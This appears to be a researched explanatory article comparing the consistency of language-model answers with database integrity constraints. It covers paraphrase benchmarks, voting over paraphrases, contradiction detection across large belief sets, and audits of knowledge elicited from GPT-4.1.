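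GPT-4.1 scored 94% on GSM8K in the original wording but got only 70% of the questions right in every wording. Some of that gap came from faulty paraphrases, because GSM8K was where human checkers disagreed with the procedure most often. A follow-up by Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, used stricter judges and added two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and BFCL (calls to software tools). The gap remained large. These are the medians for 18 to 21 models:

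| Benchmark | Correct on all | Original wording | Correct on any |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.5% | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 18.5% | 49.3% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K | 77.8% | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 | 68.9% | 84.0% | 93.4% |
| MMLU | 46.1% | 70.6% | 87.2% |
| BFCL | 58.2% | 74.2% | 84.1% |

The first paper treats "correct on any" as evidence that a model has the knowledge somewhere, since a lucky guess is unlikely when the answer could be any city in the world. That reasoning fails for multiple choice, where someone guessing among four options would be right on at least one of seven wordings 87% of the time (1 − 0.75⁷). Both measures also depend on the number of wordings, because adding more can only raise "correct on any" and lower "correct on all".

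Grades are also an imperfect measure of consistency. If a model answers "Bergen" to one wording and "Stavanger" to another, and both are wrong, the answers get the same grade and the contradiction isn't counted. Grades can also conflict when a model hasn't contradicted itself, because it answered one wording and declined to answer another. Qwen-3 1.7B's grades conflicted in 47% of the sets, but it got about 1% of SimpleQA right, so nearly all of those conflicts must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

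The follow-up directly compared the effect of rewording with random variation. Four models answered seven wordings of each question, five times per wording, with tokens picked at random. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed 17.2% of the time across wordings and 6.6% of the time across repeats. Even when the program always picked the most probable token, rerunning the GSM8K test changed 1.2% to 2.3% of the grades.

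### Newer models

In the first study, larger models generally gave more consistent answers across rewordings, and all 13 models tested predate today's strongest. Later tests suggest that ordinary rewording now causes fewer errors, though it's still possible to find wordings that cause them.

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword questions, rewarding it when the new version led another model to a wrong answer and a judge model classified the meaning as unchanged. They then used it to reword questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly. A single rewording caused an error on 6% to 10% of the questions, depending on the dataset, and at least one of five did so on 15% to 26%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the corresponding figures were 38% to 48% and 82% to 87%. Yu and colleagues argue that changes in meaning don't explain the failures. But a search for rewordings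 that cause errors will also tend to find those that the judge wrongly accepted, so these rates are probably somewhat too high.

In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 short reasoning questions and four variants of each, varying the logical form as well as the wording. One question gives the rule "If it is raining, then the ground is wet", adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. One variant replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", and another asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.

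GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 86.6%. Putting the question in the passive voice had almost no effect on accuracy. Negation caused most of the failures, and GPT-5.4 got every version right for only half of the questions built around nested negations. More reasoning raised that share to 94%, but also led GPT-5.4 to wrongly answer "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some", so the overall figure stayed at 86.6%. These variants test inference as much as recognition of a familiar question, and people also make mistakes with double negatives.

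Wording also affects newer models' creative work. In *AlienBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5's average novelty score for invented alien creatures rose from 4.26 to 6.57 when the prompt used the terms "organism" and "a planet other than Earth". This doesn't show an inconsistent belief, because a request to imagine something has no single right answer.

### Disagreement as a warning

When a question has one right answer, two different answers to it can't both be correct. Like a violated database constraint, the conflict doesn't show which one to discard. But a system can detect conflicts without an answer key, so it can check for them while in use.

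Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, leave the question intact and put an irrelevant sentence in front of it. Before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for instance, they add that many tourists visited an ancient castle at the weekend. Their measure, cross-contextual consistency, is

C3 = 1 − D(P, P′),

where P is the distribution of answers to the plain question, P′ is the distribution across the added sentences, and D is a distance between the two, scaled to run from 0 to 1. They drew 30 answers under each condition from each of 16 models, and tested how often a correct answer got a higher score than a wrong one. Chance is 50%.

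| Benchmark | C3 | Agreement of repeated samples | Agreement across paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (SVAMP) | 92% | 86% | 84% |
| Short facts (SimpleQA) | 82% | 79% | 77% |
| School statistics (MMLU) | 60% | 58% | 55% |

Agreement across paraphrases predicted correctness slightly less well than agreement across repeats of the same question, perhaps because some paraphrases changed the question. All three signals were weak on school statistics.

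A more demanding check compares a model's direct answer to a question with the answer it reaches when the question is split into steps. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, asked nine models questions such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. They also asked for the founding members, then their capitals, then the northernmost of those. Even among the most accurate models, the two answers agreed at most 59.7% of the time on the hardest benchmark. Splitting the question raised the accuracy of weaker models, in one case by 29 points, but it did little for GPT-5.1 and often made it slightly less accurate.

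The comparison was still useful for the strong models, because declining to answer whenever the two routes disagreed caught errors better than standard uncertainty estimates did. Madhwal and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct direct answers on which the routes agreed could outnumber those on which they disagreed by more than 50 to 1. That ratio alone is weak evidence that agreement signals correctness, since a model whose two routes agreed on 98% of questions, whether its answers were right or wrong, would have a ratio of 49 to 1.

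### Rewriting every question into one form

A direct remedy, by analogy with databases, is to convert each question to a standard, or canonical, form before the model answers it. Let c be the program that does this. If c(g(x)) = c(x), where g(x) is a rewording of x, the model receives the same text for both wordings and, apart from random variation, must give the same answer. The canonical form then works like a key for questions. Like a database key, it can fail by differing between two wordings of one question (a false split) or by being the same for two different questions (a false merge).

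*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an add-on that does something similar, mainly to help a search program find relevant documents. It rewrites the last message of a conversation as a question that makes sense alone, so "And Oslo?" might become "Which country is Oslo in?" But it rewrites only when necessary, so two clear questions with different wordings would stay different.

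The first study by Faghih and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much accuracy canonical rewriting could add. On GSM8K, all 13 models scored higher on the original wording than on the average paraphrase, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. A rewriter that always recovered the original wording could add about that much, or less if faulty paraphrases caused part of the gap. On TruthfulQA, scores on the original wording ranged from 3.9 points higher to 2.9 points lower, so rewriting might add nothing there.

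A canonical wording can also cause the system to give everyone the same wrong answer if the model fails on that wording. In the follow-up, the median model's result on the original wording contradicted its result on most other wordings for 15% of TruthfulQA questions.

Rewriting also requires an extra model call and introduces errors of its own. When Yu and colleagues compared paraphrasing models on TruthfulQA, a judge found that Qwen2.5-3B kept the meaning in 65% of its rewrites, DeepSeek-V3 in 96% and Qwen3-8B in 99%. Qwen3-8B did so largely by making near copies. A canonical rewriter can't rely on near copies, because it has to turn very different wordings into the same text.

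### Voting over paraphrases

A system can instead ask several versions of a question and return the most common answer. Suppose a question has one right and one tempting wrong answer, and each wording independently gets the right one with probability 0.7. Two single answers then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A majority of five wordings is right with probability

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84,

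and two such votes disagree only 27% of the time. Now suppose the probability is 0.3. The votes again disagree 27% of the time, but they are right only 16% of the time, compared with 30% for a single answer. Voting makes the answers more consistent in both cases, and more accurate only where the model was already right more often than not.

In the first study by Faghih and colleagues, voting beat the original wording in only 8 of the 52 combinations of model and benchmark, and never by more than 3.8 points. Faulty paraphrases partly explain this. With stricter checks on the GSM8K paraphrases, voting beat the original wording for 7 of the 13 models, though the gain exceeded 2 points only for GPT-3.5 and the smallest Qwen model.

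Voting over repeated samples of one wording has the same weakness. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science questions and found that voting hurt on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Voting helps on easier material. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), taking 16 samples instead of one raised Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score from 90.1% to 93.4%, but increased the average output length from 285 tokens to 4,560.

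Other methods have the model compare the alternatives itself. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) has it answer several paraphrases, shorten each answer to a word or two and choose the best from the list. The resulting questions and answers can also serve as training data. Faghih and colleagues tried a version that takes less compute, in which the model writes some paraphrases and then answers once with all of them in view. With this method, six of seven models answered more SimpleQA questions correctly, but most also guessed more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, and its wrong ones from 39.5% to 68.2%.

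### Questions that only look the same

Both remedies need to know which questions are equivalent. Each of these pairs, about the small database before the divorce, could easily pass for a paraphrase:

| First question | Second question | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Ana's husband work? | Where does Tomas Berg work? | The first presupposes a marriage |
| Where does Tomas live? | Where did Tomas live in 2015? | Date |
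| Do any Harbour Press staff live in Lisbon? | Do all Harbour Press staff live in Lisbon? | Scope |

The two questions in the first pair currently have the same answer, as do the two in the third, and the two in the second if Tomas hasn't moved since 2015. Comparing answers would therefore not show that the questions differ. Two database queries are equivalent only if they return the same result in *every* permitted state, and none of these pairs meets that condition. A divorce would make the answers differ in the first pair, a house move in the second, and a new employee in Oslo in the third.

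A canonical rewriter that merged the first pair would work until the divorce, after which the model would name an employer for a husband Ana no longer has. Voting wouldn't help, because paraphrases of "Where does Ana's husband work?" are likely to keep the assumption that she has one. All five paraphrases could return Harbour Press, and the unanimous vote would look like strong evidence. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) lists other wording that carries assumptions, including verbs like "realise" and words like "again". Paraphrases can also drop a date. If three of five versions of the 2015 question lose the year, they will outvote the two that kept it.

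The entailment check that Faghih and colleagues used should detect that the questions in the third pair aren't equivalent. If all the staff live in Lisbon then some do, assuming there are any, but the reverse doesn't follow. It is less clear that the check would detect a difference in presupposition, since both questions in the first pair are about where one man works.

A test of invariance also needs pairs of questions whose answers must differ. Without them, a model that answered "Lisbon" to everything would get a perfect score. Gu and Chen included one such change, from "Is the ground wet?" to "Is the ground not wet?", and GPT-5.4 answered both versions correctly in 98.6% of cases. Testing changes to presuppositions or dates would require separate pairs.

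A belief store can make these distinctions explicit, because a structured query has to specify the row, the column, the date and whether "any" or "all" is meant. Two questions translated into the same query get the same value. But a language model usually has to do the translation, and the query it produces can depend on the wording. For the question about Ana's husband, the correct query starts at P1 and follows spouse_id. If the model queries P2 directly because it has learned that Ana married Tomas, the store will still return Harbour Press after the divorce, however the user words the question.

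## Schema constraints and contradiction detection

A model that gives the same answer to every wording of a question can still contradict itself across questions. For example, it might give Tomas as Ana's spouse but someone else as Tomas's spouse. A database catches this conflict with a declared rule that relates one value to the other. A program that looks for contradictions in text usually has no such rule, so it has to judge whether both sentences can be true.

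### The rules a schema can contain

| Constraint | What it requires | In the small database |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Every value in a column is of one kind | A birth year is a whole number, so "the eighties" can't go in |
| NOT NULL | A column has no empty values | Everybody has a name |
| CHECK | A condition holds within each row | A birth year is between 1900 and 2026 |
| Uniqueness | No two rows share a value | No two people have the same spouse_id |
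| Functional dependency | Rows that agree on one column agree on another | Rows with the same city_id have the same country |
| Denial constraint | A certain combination of rows never occurs | Nobody's spouse is married to a third person |
| Assertion | A condition holds across whole tables | Every employer has at least one person on its staff |

In logic, most of these rules have the form "if these rows exist, then this follows". A functional dependency ends in an equation, such as the two countries being equal. A denial constraint ends in a contradiction, because the rows before the arrow must never occur together:

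Spouse(p, q) ∧ Spouse(q, r) ∧ r ≠ p ⇒ false.

Integrity constraints often accept empty values. Oracle accepts a row when its CHECK condition is true *or unknown*, so a person with no birth year passes the check on birth years. Two people with no spouse don't violate uniqueness either. The denial constraint above also allows Ana to list Tomas as her spouse while Tomas's entry is empty. The rule declared when the database was set up is stricter, because it then requires Tomas's entry to list Ana. Whether a missing fact should count as a violation is a separate question.

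### How a database finds a violation

Suppose the people table has a million rows and a clerk adds a person with the person_id P500. The database checks for a duplicate using an index, a sorted copy of the person_id column arranged as a tree, so it doesn't have to read every row. Each block of the tree holds a few hundred values and pointers to the blocks below. If a block has 200 entries, three levels cover 200³ = 8 million values. The database therefore reads three blocks to reach the only place where P500 could be, and rejects the new row if P500 is already there.

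This works because equal values always sort to the same place. The database also saves work by checking only what changed. The previous state satisfied every rule, so a new birth year can only break a rule that involves birth years. To test the CHECK on birth years, the database only has to look at the changed row.

Assertions are harder to check because a change to any of several tables might break them. For example, a rule might require every employer in Lisbon to have at least one person on its staff. Adding an employer in Lisbon or removing a member of staff can break this rule, but hiring somebody or adding an employer in Oslo can't. Wildish (2026), in *CREATE ASSERTION*, explains how a program can use a rule's logical form to work out which changes could break it, and then recheck only the employers that a change affects.

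Checks can also fail when two clerks work at once. Suppose Harbour Press has two employees, Ana and Tomas. If one clerk removes Ana while another removes Tomas, each check can find the other employee still in the table, so both changes pass and the firm ends up with no staff. A reply to Eisentraut's *SQL assertions prototype*, a patch for the open-source database PostgreSQL, describes the same failure with a table that must never be empty. To prevent it, the database must treat the two transactions as if one had finished before the other began, which slows the system for everyone.

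The standard for SQL, the usual language for databases, has included assertions since 1992. Koppelaars wrote in *SQL Assertions / Declarative multi-row constraints* in 2016 that Oracle was considering them, and Oracle has supported them since release 23.26.1. PostgreSQL still doesn't. In February 2026, Magueta offered in *CREATE ASSERTION* to start work on the feature, and the PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane replied that everyone who had looked at it had "run away screaming". He cited performance, complexity and the risk of deadlock, where transactions wait for each other indefinitely. The standard's permission rules would also let anyone allowed to read a table block changes to it by declaring an assertion that the changes would break.

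### Detecting contradictions in text

Most programs for finding contradictions in text are either entailment models or language-model judges. An entailment model estimates whether one sentence follows from another, and can also label the two as contradictory. A language-model judge is a general model prompted to check whether two passages conflict.

*LegalWiz* (2025) compared an entailment model with a language model judge on legal documents with planted contradictions. The entailment model found 81.6% of the contradictions within documents, but only 37.3% of those it reported were real. The judge found 76.3%, and 74.4% of those it reported were real. A weighted combination of the two did much better than either, with an F1 of 89.5%. Planted contradictions may be easier to find than those people write by accident.

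Legal language is difficult for entailment models. *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) notes that such models score above 90% on general benchmarks, but one of them scored 66% on a test about statutes. Brackin studies contradictions within a company's privacy policy, where a more basic difficulty arises because two sentences may contradict each other only under a definition that neither states. A policy may promise "we do not sell your personal information" and elsewhere describe giving customers' identifiers to advertising partners. Both sentences can be true if giving isn't selling. But in a 2022 case against the retailer Sephora, California's attorney general determined that sharing data with advertising partners was a sale under state law. With that definition as a background rule, the two sentences contradict each other.

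Brackin had three language models vote on pairs of sentences and found at least one contradiction in 15 of 123 policies collected in 2026 (12.2%). A second run with different models gave 13.0%. When Brackin stopped discarding pairs with dissimilar wording, the figure rose to 20.3%. No expert checked the verdicts, so nobody knows how many of these contradictions are real. A database designer avoids this uncertainty by defining violations before any data are entered.

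### Half a trillion pairs

A set of n beliefs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million beliefs have about 500 billion. A detector that checked a thousand pairs a second would need about 16 years to check them all. An index can't shorten the search as it does for duplicate keys, because contradictory sentences don't sort to the same place.

Detectors therefore select candidate pairs first, much as blocking does in entity resolution. The usual method converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages on similar topics, and compares each passage only with its nearest neighbours. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) tested this method on about 84 policy documents from an American police department. They contain 19,737 passages, which make 195 million pairs.

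When the researchers gave the system's judge pairs of conflicting passages, it recognised 73% of the conflicts. But the search put the conflicting passage among the ten nearest neighbours only 57% of the time, so the whole system would find about 42% of conflicts (0.57 × 0.73). The search does well when the wording is similar. Two passages that set minimums of 20 and 16 hours, for example, were each other's nearest neighbours. But it missed the conflict between a rule that narcotics officers never wear uniform off duty and a rule that officers must wear uniform on extra-duty jobs. Neither passage was among the other's 20 nearest neighbours, because an embedding reflects a passage's overall topic and a conflict can depend on one detail.

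A second system had a cheap model compare every passage of one document with a list of the requirements in another, and a stronger model check whatever the cheap one flagged. It didn't use similarity. When given the conflicting pair, this system recognised 88.5% of the conflicts, compared with 65.4% for an entailment model, but it caught 61.5% when it had to find the pair itself. The benchmark has only 26 conflicts, so each accounts for nearly four percentage points, but both systems were much better at judging a pair than at finding it.

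Checking every pair is too expensive. Checking the roughly 4,800 pairs from the neighbour search across the department's library cost $13. At that price, checking all 195 million pairs would cost around $530,000, and checking every pair among a million beliefs would cost about $1.4 billion. Cheaper models would reduce the cost but not the number of pairs.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a search has reduced the 500 billion pairs to a million candidates, of which 1,000 are real contradictions. The detector finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the compatible pairs:

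| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real contradictions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Compatible pairs | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms are right, or about 8%. A person would have to read twelve alarms to find one contradiction.

A false-positive rate of 1% is also optimistic. In one test in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), language models wrongly flagged between 12% and 40% of consistent documents, depending on the model and the prompting method. One method with GPT-4o flagged 67% of the inconsistent documents and 14.4% of the consistent ones. About 82% of the documents it flagged were inconsistent, because roughly half of the documents in the test were. If only one item in a thousand were inconsistent, fewer than 1 in 200 flagged items would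 be inconsistent at the same error rates.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Running the 10,890 flagged pairs through another detector with the same error rates would then leave 810 real contradictions and about 100 false alarms, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes overlap. For example, if two people named Ana Duarte have different birth years, two detectors that assume they are the same person will both report a contradiction.

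*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a program that takes one statement from English Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that conflicts with it, looking up ambiguous names and technical terms as it goes. In one case, Wikipedia gave 1515 as the year a French nobleman received the title of Duke of Châtellerault, but a table elsewhere dated the title to 1492.

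CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of them. Semnani and colleagues therefore estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact in it. About half of the flags were correct, a far better rate than 8%, mainly because contradictions are more common per fact than per pair. CLAIRE still wrongly flagged 21 facts, about 3% of the consistent ones.

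On a harder test set of facts that an earlier filter had flagged as suspicious, CLAIRE gave an inconsistent fact a higher score than a consistent one 75.1% of the time (chance is 50%). It used GPT-4o, and current models would probably do better. Typical false alarms involved people with the same name, facts about different dates, and rounded numbers. CLAIRE also sometimes treated "Alice believes Earth is flat" as contradicting "Bob believes Earth is round". Even so, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than without it.

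More than half of the inconsistencies in the test data were numerical, and many of those were dates or quantities that differed by one. A database with one cell for each dukedom's date couldn't store two different dates for the same dukedom. But somebody would first have to turn the sentences into rows and work out which dukedom each sentence is about.

### Contradictions that no pair reveals

Consider three claims about Ana, Tomas and a third person, Eva:

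1. Ana is older than Tomas.
2. Tomas is older than Eva.
3. Eva is older than Ana.

Any two of them can be true together, as these invented birth years show:

| Claims | Ana | Tomas | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 |
| 2 and 3 | 1990 | 1980 | 1985 |
| 1 and 3 | 1985 | 1990 | 1980 |

The three claims can't all be true, since Ana would then be older than herself. A detector that compares claims two at a time will miss this contradiction even if it judges every pair correctly.

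He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, use an argument about graph colouring to prove that a large set of claims can be inconsistent even when removing any one claim would make it consistent. In a version with people and cities, ten people live in a country with nine cities, and for each of the 45 pairs of people there is a claim that the two live in different cities. The claims can't all be true, because at least two people must share a city. But if any one claim is removed, that pair can share a city and the other 44 claims can all be true. Checking pairs, triples or even groups of 44 claims would therefore find no contradiction.

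Checking larger groups soon becomes impractical. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) counts the model calls needed to check N retrieved documents: N for single documents, N(N − 1)/2 for pairs and N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 for triples. For 20 documents, that is 20, 190 and 1,140 calls. Checking every triple in a set of a million beliefs would take about 167 quadrillion calls.

Pairwise checking also raises more false alarms as a set grows, as *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) points out. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one pair in 36% of consistent sets of ten statements and in 99% of consistent sets of 30.

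He and colleagues avoid listing every group by asking a language model whether a whole set of claims is consistent. If it isn't, their program finds the conflict by splitting the set in two and asking about each half. If one half is inconsistent, the program continues with that half. If both are consistent, the conflict must include claims from each, so the program keeps one half as background while it searches the other for the claims involved, then swaps the halves. For a conflict of k claims in a set of n, the number of questions grows in proportion to k log n. Finding three conflicting claims among 1,000 would take a few dozen questions, while checking every triple would take 166 million. This assumes that the model judges every set correctly, and judging a set of 1,000 claims is much harder than judging a pair.

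The small database can't contain the contradiction about ages because it stores one birth year for each person and works out who is older when somebody asks. With single birth years, A can't be older than B, B older than C, and C older than A. A belief store could work the same way for some subjects, but it would need a precise birth year for everybody, and a text that contains only "Ana is older than Tomas" doesn't provide one.

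### Counting broken rules

If researchers have a list of rules, they can test a model on those rules and count how many it breaks. The obvious measure is the share of all rules broken, but a rule such as "if Ana is married to Tomas, then Tomas is married to Ana" can't fail unless the model first agrees that Ana is married to Tomas. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, therefore introduced the conditional violation rate:

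τ = (rules broken) / (rules whose condition the model believes).

Here are four invented systems, each tested on 1,000 rules about marriages:

| System | Conditions believed | Rules broken | Share of all rules broken | Conditional violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 40 | 4% | 20% |
| Cautious | 10 | 5 | 0.5% | 50% |
| Affirms nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0/0 |
| Affirms everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

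The cautious system scores better than the ordinary one on the simple share, although it breaks half of the rules it could break. The system that affirms nothing gets a perfect 0% on the simple share. Its conditional rate is undefined, but a program that reports 0/0 as zero will give it a perfect score there too. A system that affirmed one marriage in both directions and nothing else would have a defined conditional rate of 0%.

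A system that answers yes to everything also gets a perfect score, because it accepts every conclusion along with every condition. Rules that forbid combinations, such as having two spouses, would detect this system but not the silent one, so the rate needs to be reported with the number of conditions believed and the accuracy of the answers.

Li and colleagues applied the measure to entailment models themselves. If one sentence contradicts another, the second must contradict the first, just as a database's test for equal values must give the same result in either order. A model based on BERT, a language model from 2018, broke this rule on 18.1% of all pairs and on 59.6% of the pairs it labeled as contradictions in at least one order. The model is old, but the result is a reason to test any detector in both orders.

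### An audit of 100 million statements

A single query can check a rule against any number of structured facts. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) made this possible for GPT-4.1. A program questioned the model about one entity after another, collecting 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities in 18 days at a cost of $14,136. A second program then merged relations with similar names, reducing their number from 936,000 to 381,000. In an automatic check of 1,000 triples against web search results, 75.5% were true and 19.5% false.

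Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, examined how consistent the elicited knowledge base was. Only 16% of its statements that one person is another's spouse had a matching statement in the other direction. For siblings the figure was 23%, the highest among the 20 most common symmetric relations.

A counterpart may be missing only because the program never prompted for it. To test this, Ghosh and colleagues took 100 one-sided spouse statements and prompted GPT-4.1 for the missing half. It gave the expected name 9% of the time, gave no answer 13% of the time, and made up an answer the other 78% of the time. Incomplete prompting therefore explains few of the gaps.

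The paper concludes that the model can't judge whether a relation is symmetric, which is more than the test shows. A model might recognise perfectly well that marriage is symmetric but fail at the harder task of recalling the name of an obscure person's spouse. Some of the original statements were probably also false, which would make their "missing" halves false too. A yes-or-no question that includes the original statement would test knowledge of the rule more directly.

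Other faults came from the extraction program rather than from GPT-4.1:

| What the audit found | Probable source |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 rarely supplies the other half of a marriage | The model |
| The relation "founder" seems to run in both directions | Extraction: the merging step combined "founder" with "founder of" |
| Eliza Hamilton, a character in the play *Hamilton*, turns into a real person | Extraction: the program lost track of which Eliza it was asking about |
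| The relation "children" sometimes has names and sometimes a number | Unclear: nobody had declared a type for it |
| One entity appears as several subjects | Extraction: nothing merged the different names |

More than 4,000 statements about family relations linked real people to fictional characters. A type constraint requiring a character's spouse to be a character would flag these, though some might be legitimate. Ghosh and colleagues regard the mixture of names and numbers under "children" as a sign of inconsistency inside the model. But "three" and a list of three names are both sensible answers to a question about somebody's children and don't contradict each other.

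The duplicate subjects may also explain some of the missing counterparts. The audit found 112,000 subjects with 124,000 alternative names between them, so the database lists at least 2% of its entities more than once. If Ana's entry names her husband as "T. Berg" and the entry for "Tomas Berg" names Ana, a query that matches exact names will report two one-sided marriages.

Ghosh and colleagues also collected 50 statements that they could not verify as correct. In 32 of them, the subject was real but the object was wrong. For example, one had William McKinley representing Ohio's 7th congressional district instead of the 17th. Nine had obscure, ambiguous or nonexistent subjects, and nine had dubious relations that the merging step probably caused. The model was therefore the likely source of most of these errors, but not of a substantial minority.

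### Declaring rules for a model's output

Some database systems now let a query call a language model on every row, for example to extract a diagnosis from each patient's notes. Lee, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Integrity Constraints*, propose declaring rules for the model's answers in the same query. An ordinary integrity constraint guards changes to stored data, while a semantic one guards what the model returns. They developed the goals for the design with Rhode Island Hospital, and their main example is a query that looks for patients who may have sepsis. The rules are of six kinds:

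| Kind | Example | How the system checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | A date of birth has the form YYYY-MM-DD | Exactly |
| Inclusion or exclusion | A summary leaves out test results | Exactly for fixed words, with a model for topics |
| Grounding | Extracted laboratory results appear in the patient's record | Exactly for copied text, with a model for summaries |
| Soundness | The reasoning behind a prediction of sepsis is valid | With a model |
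| Relevance | An extracted history is medical, not social | With a model |
| Assertion | Every web address in a report leads to a working site | With a test that the user supplies |

The user writes ASSERT, followed by the rule. When an answer breaks the rule, the system asks the model again, up to a limit the user sets. If the last attempt also fails, the system can keep the answer, drop the row, or cancel the whole query. It can also enforce some rules while the model is writing. For a date, it would block any token that didn't fit the required form.

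Exact checks are as dependable as a CHECK constraint, but like a CHECK constraint, they accept a wrong value if it satisfies the rule. Suppose a query extracts Ana's birth year from a biography that also gives her sister's, and it returns the sister's year, 1979. That value passes the domain rule because it is a whole number in the permitted range, and it passes the grounding rule because it appears word for word in the source.

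Checks that use a model can miss violations. If one answer in ten breaks a rule, and the model misses a tenth of those but never raises a false alarm, about 1.1% of the accepted answers will still break the rule (0.01/0.91). A table of 10,000 accepted answers would then contain about 110 violations while appearing to satisfy the constraint. Lee and colleagues want the system to show users the precision and recall of each such check, measured on answers that people have labelled. Their paper proposes a design and reports no experiments, so it doesn't establish how well the checks would work.

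Most of these rules compare an answer with its own source or instructions, not with the model's other answers. If one document lists Ana as an employee of Harbour Press and another lists her as an employee of Fjord Energy, each extraction can match its source. Detecting the conflict would require an assertion that nobody has two employers and a way to tell that both documents are about the same Ana.

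The declared rules can also conflict. Lee and colleagues describe a query that asks for full details of a patient's conditions but excludes personal information, which may include the dates and the doctors' names. If it does, no answer can satisfy both rules, and retrying would only waste money. They propose keeping constraints in a shared store and checking them for such conflicts in advance, partly by logic and partly by asking a language model.

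## Missing facts, degrees of belief and context

The rules so far must always hold. For example, nobody has two birth years, and if Ann is married to Bob, then Bob is married to Ann. Many beliefs don't fit rules like these. People lack some facts, hold some views with only moderate confidence, and accept some claims that are true only within a novel or, like a person's address, only for a time.

### What a missing entry means

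Suppose a firm's database has the rule that every employee has a tax number, and a clerk adds an employee called Mary without entering one. Under the *closed-world assumption*, whatever the database doesn't list is false, so Mary has no tax number and her row breaks the rule. Under the *open-world assumption*, whatever it doesn't list is unknown, so Mary may have a number that nobody has entered.

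Motik, Horrocks and Sattler (2009), in *Bridging the Gap Between OWL and Relational Databases*, compare ordinary databases with OWL, a standard language for describing knowledge on the web. Databases assume a closed world, while OWL assumes an open one. A database uses the rule to check data, so it rejects Mary's row because her number is missing. An OWL program uses the same rule to infer new facts, so it accepts the row and concludes that Mary has some unknown number.

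In an open world, there is more than one way to define when stored facts satisfy a rule. On the consistency reading, they satisfy it if the facts and the rule could all be true together. On the entailment reading, the facts must logically guarantee the rule. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter proposed a third reading in the 1980s. As Motik and colleagues explain, Reiter took a constraint to describe the allowed states of the database rather than the world. The rule about tax numbers then becomes

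K Employee(x) ⇒ there is a y such that K TaxNumber(x, y),

where K p means that the database "knows" p, in the sense that p follows from the stored facts. The three readings diverge even on tiny databases:

| Stored facts | Consistency | Entailment | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| Mary is an employee | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Mary is an employee with tax number 123 | satisfied | violated | satisfied |

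The consistency reading is too lenient, since Mary would break the rule only if the database stated that she has no tax number. The entailment reading is too strict, since a database with a complete record for Mary would still fail if it didn't rule out an unlisted employee without a number. Only the knowledge reading gives the results a designer would want. In a closed world, exactly one state of affairs fits the stored facts, so all three readings agree and designers of ordinary databases don't have to choose between them.

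The position of K matters too. If the right-hand side is K(there is a y such that TaxNumber(x, y)), the database only has to imply that Mary has some tax number. Motik and colleagues compare this to a tax return on which a person ticks a box marked "Married" without naming the spouse, which is enough if the law gives married people a tax cut.

Now suppose a language model names B as A's spouse. Since marriage runs both ways, it should name A when somebody asks about B. It might answer in other ways:

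| Answer about B's spouse | Consistency | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A | satisfied | satisfied |
| "I don't know" | satisfied | violated |
| C (if nobody can have two spouses) | violated | violated |
| "B is not married" | violated | violated |

"I don't know" leaves a gap, while the last two answers contradict what the model said about A. A belief store can fill a gap by treating the rule as OWL would and adding the missing half, but resolving a contradiction requires deciding which claim to give up. A test that counts both as violations mixes two problems. One example is a test that reports how few of GPT-4.1's spouse statements have a counterpart. Such a test can also encourage guessing, because a model can avoid gaps by making up a name.

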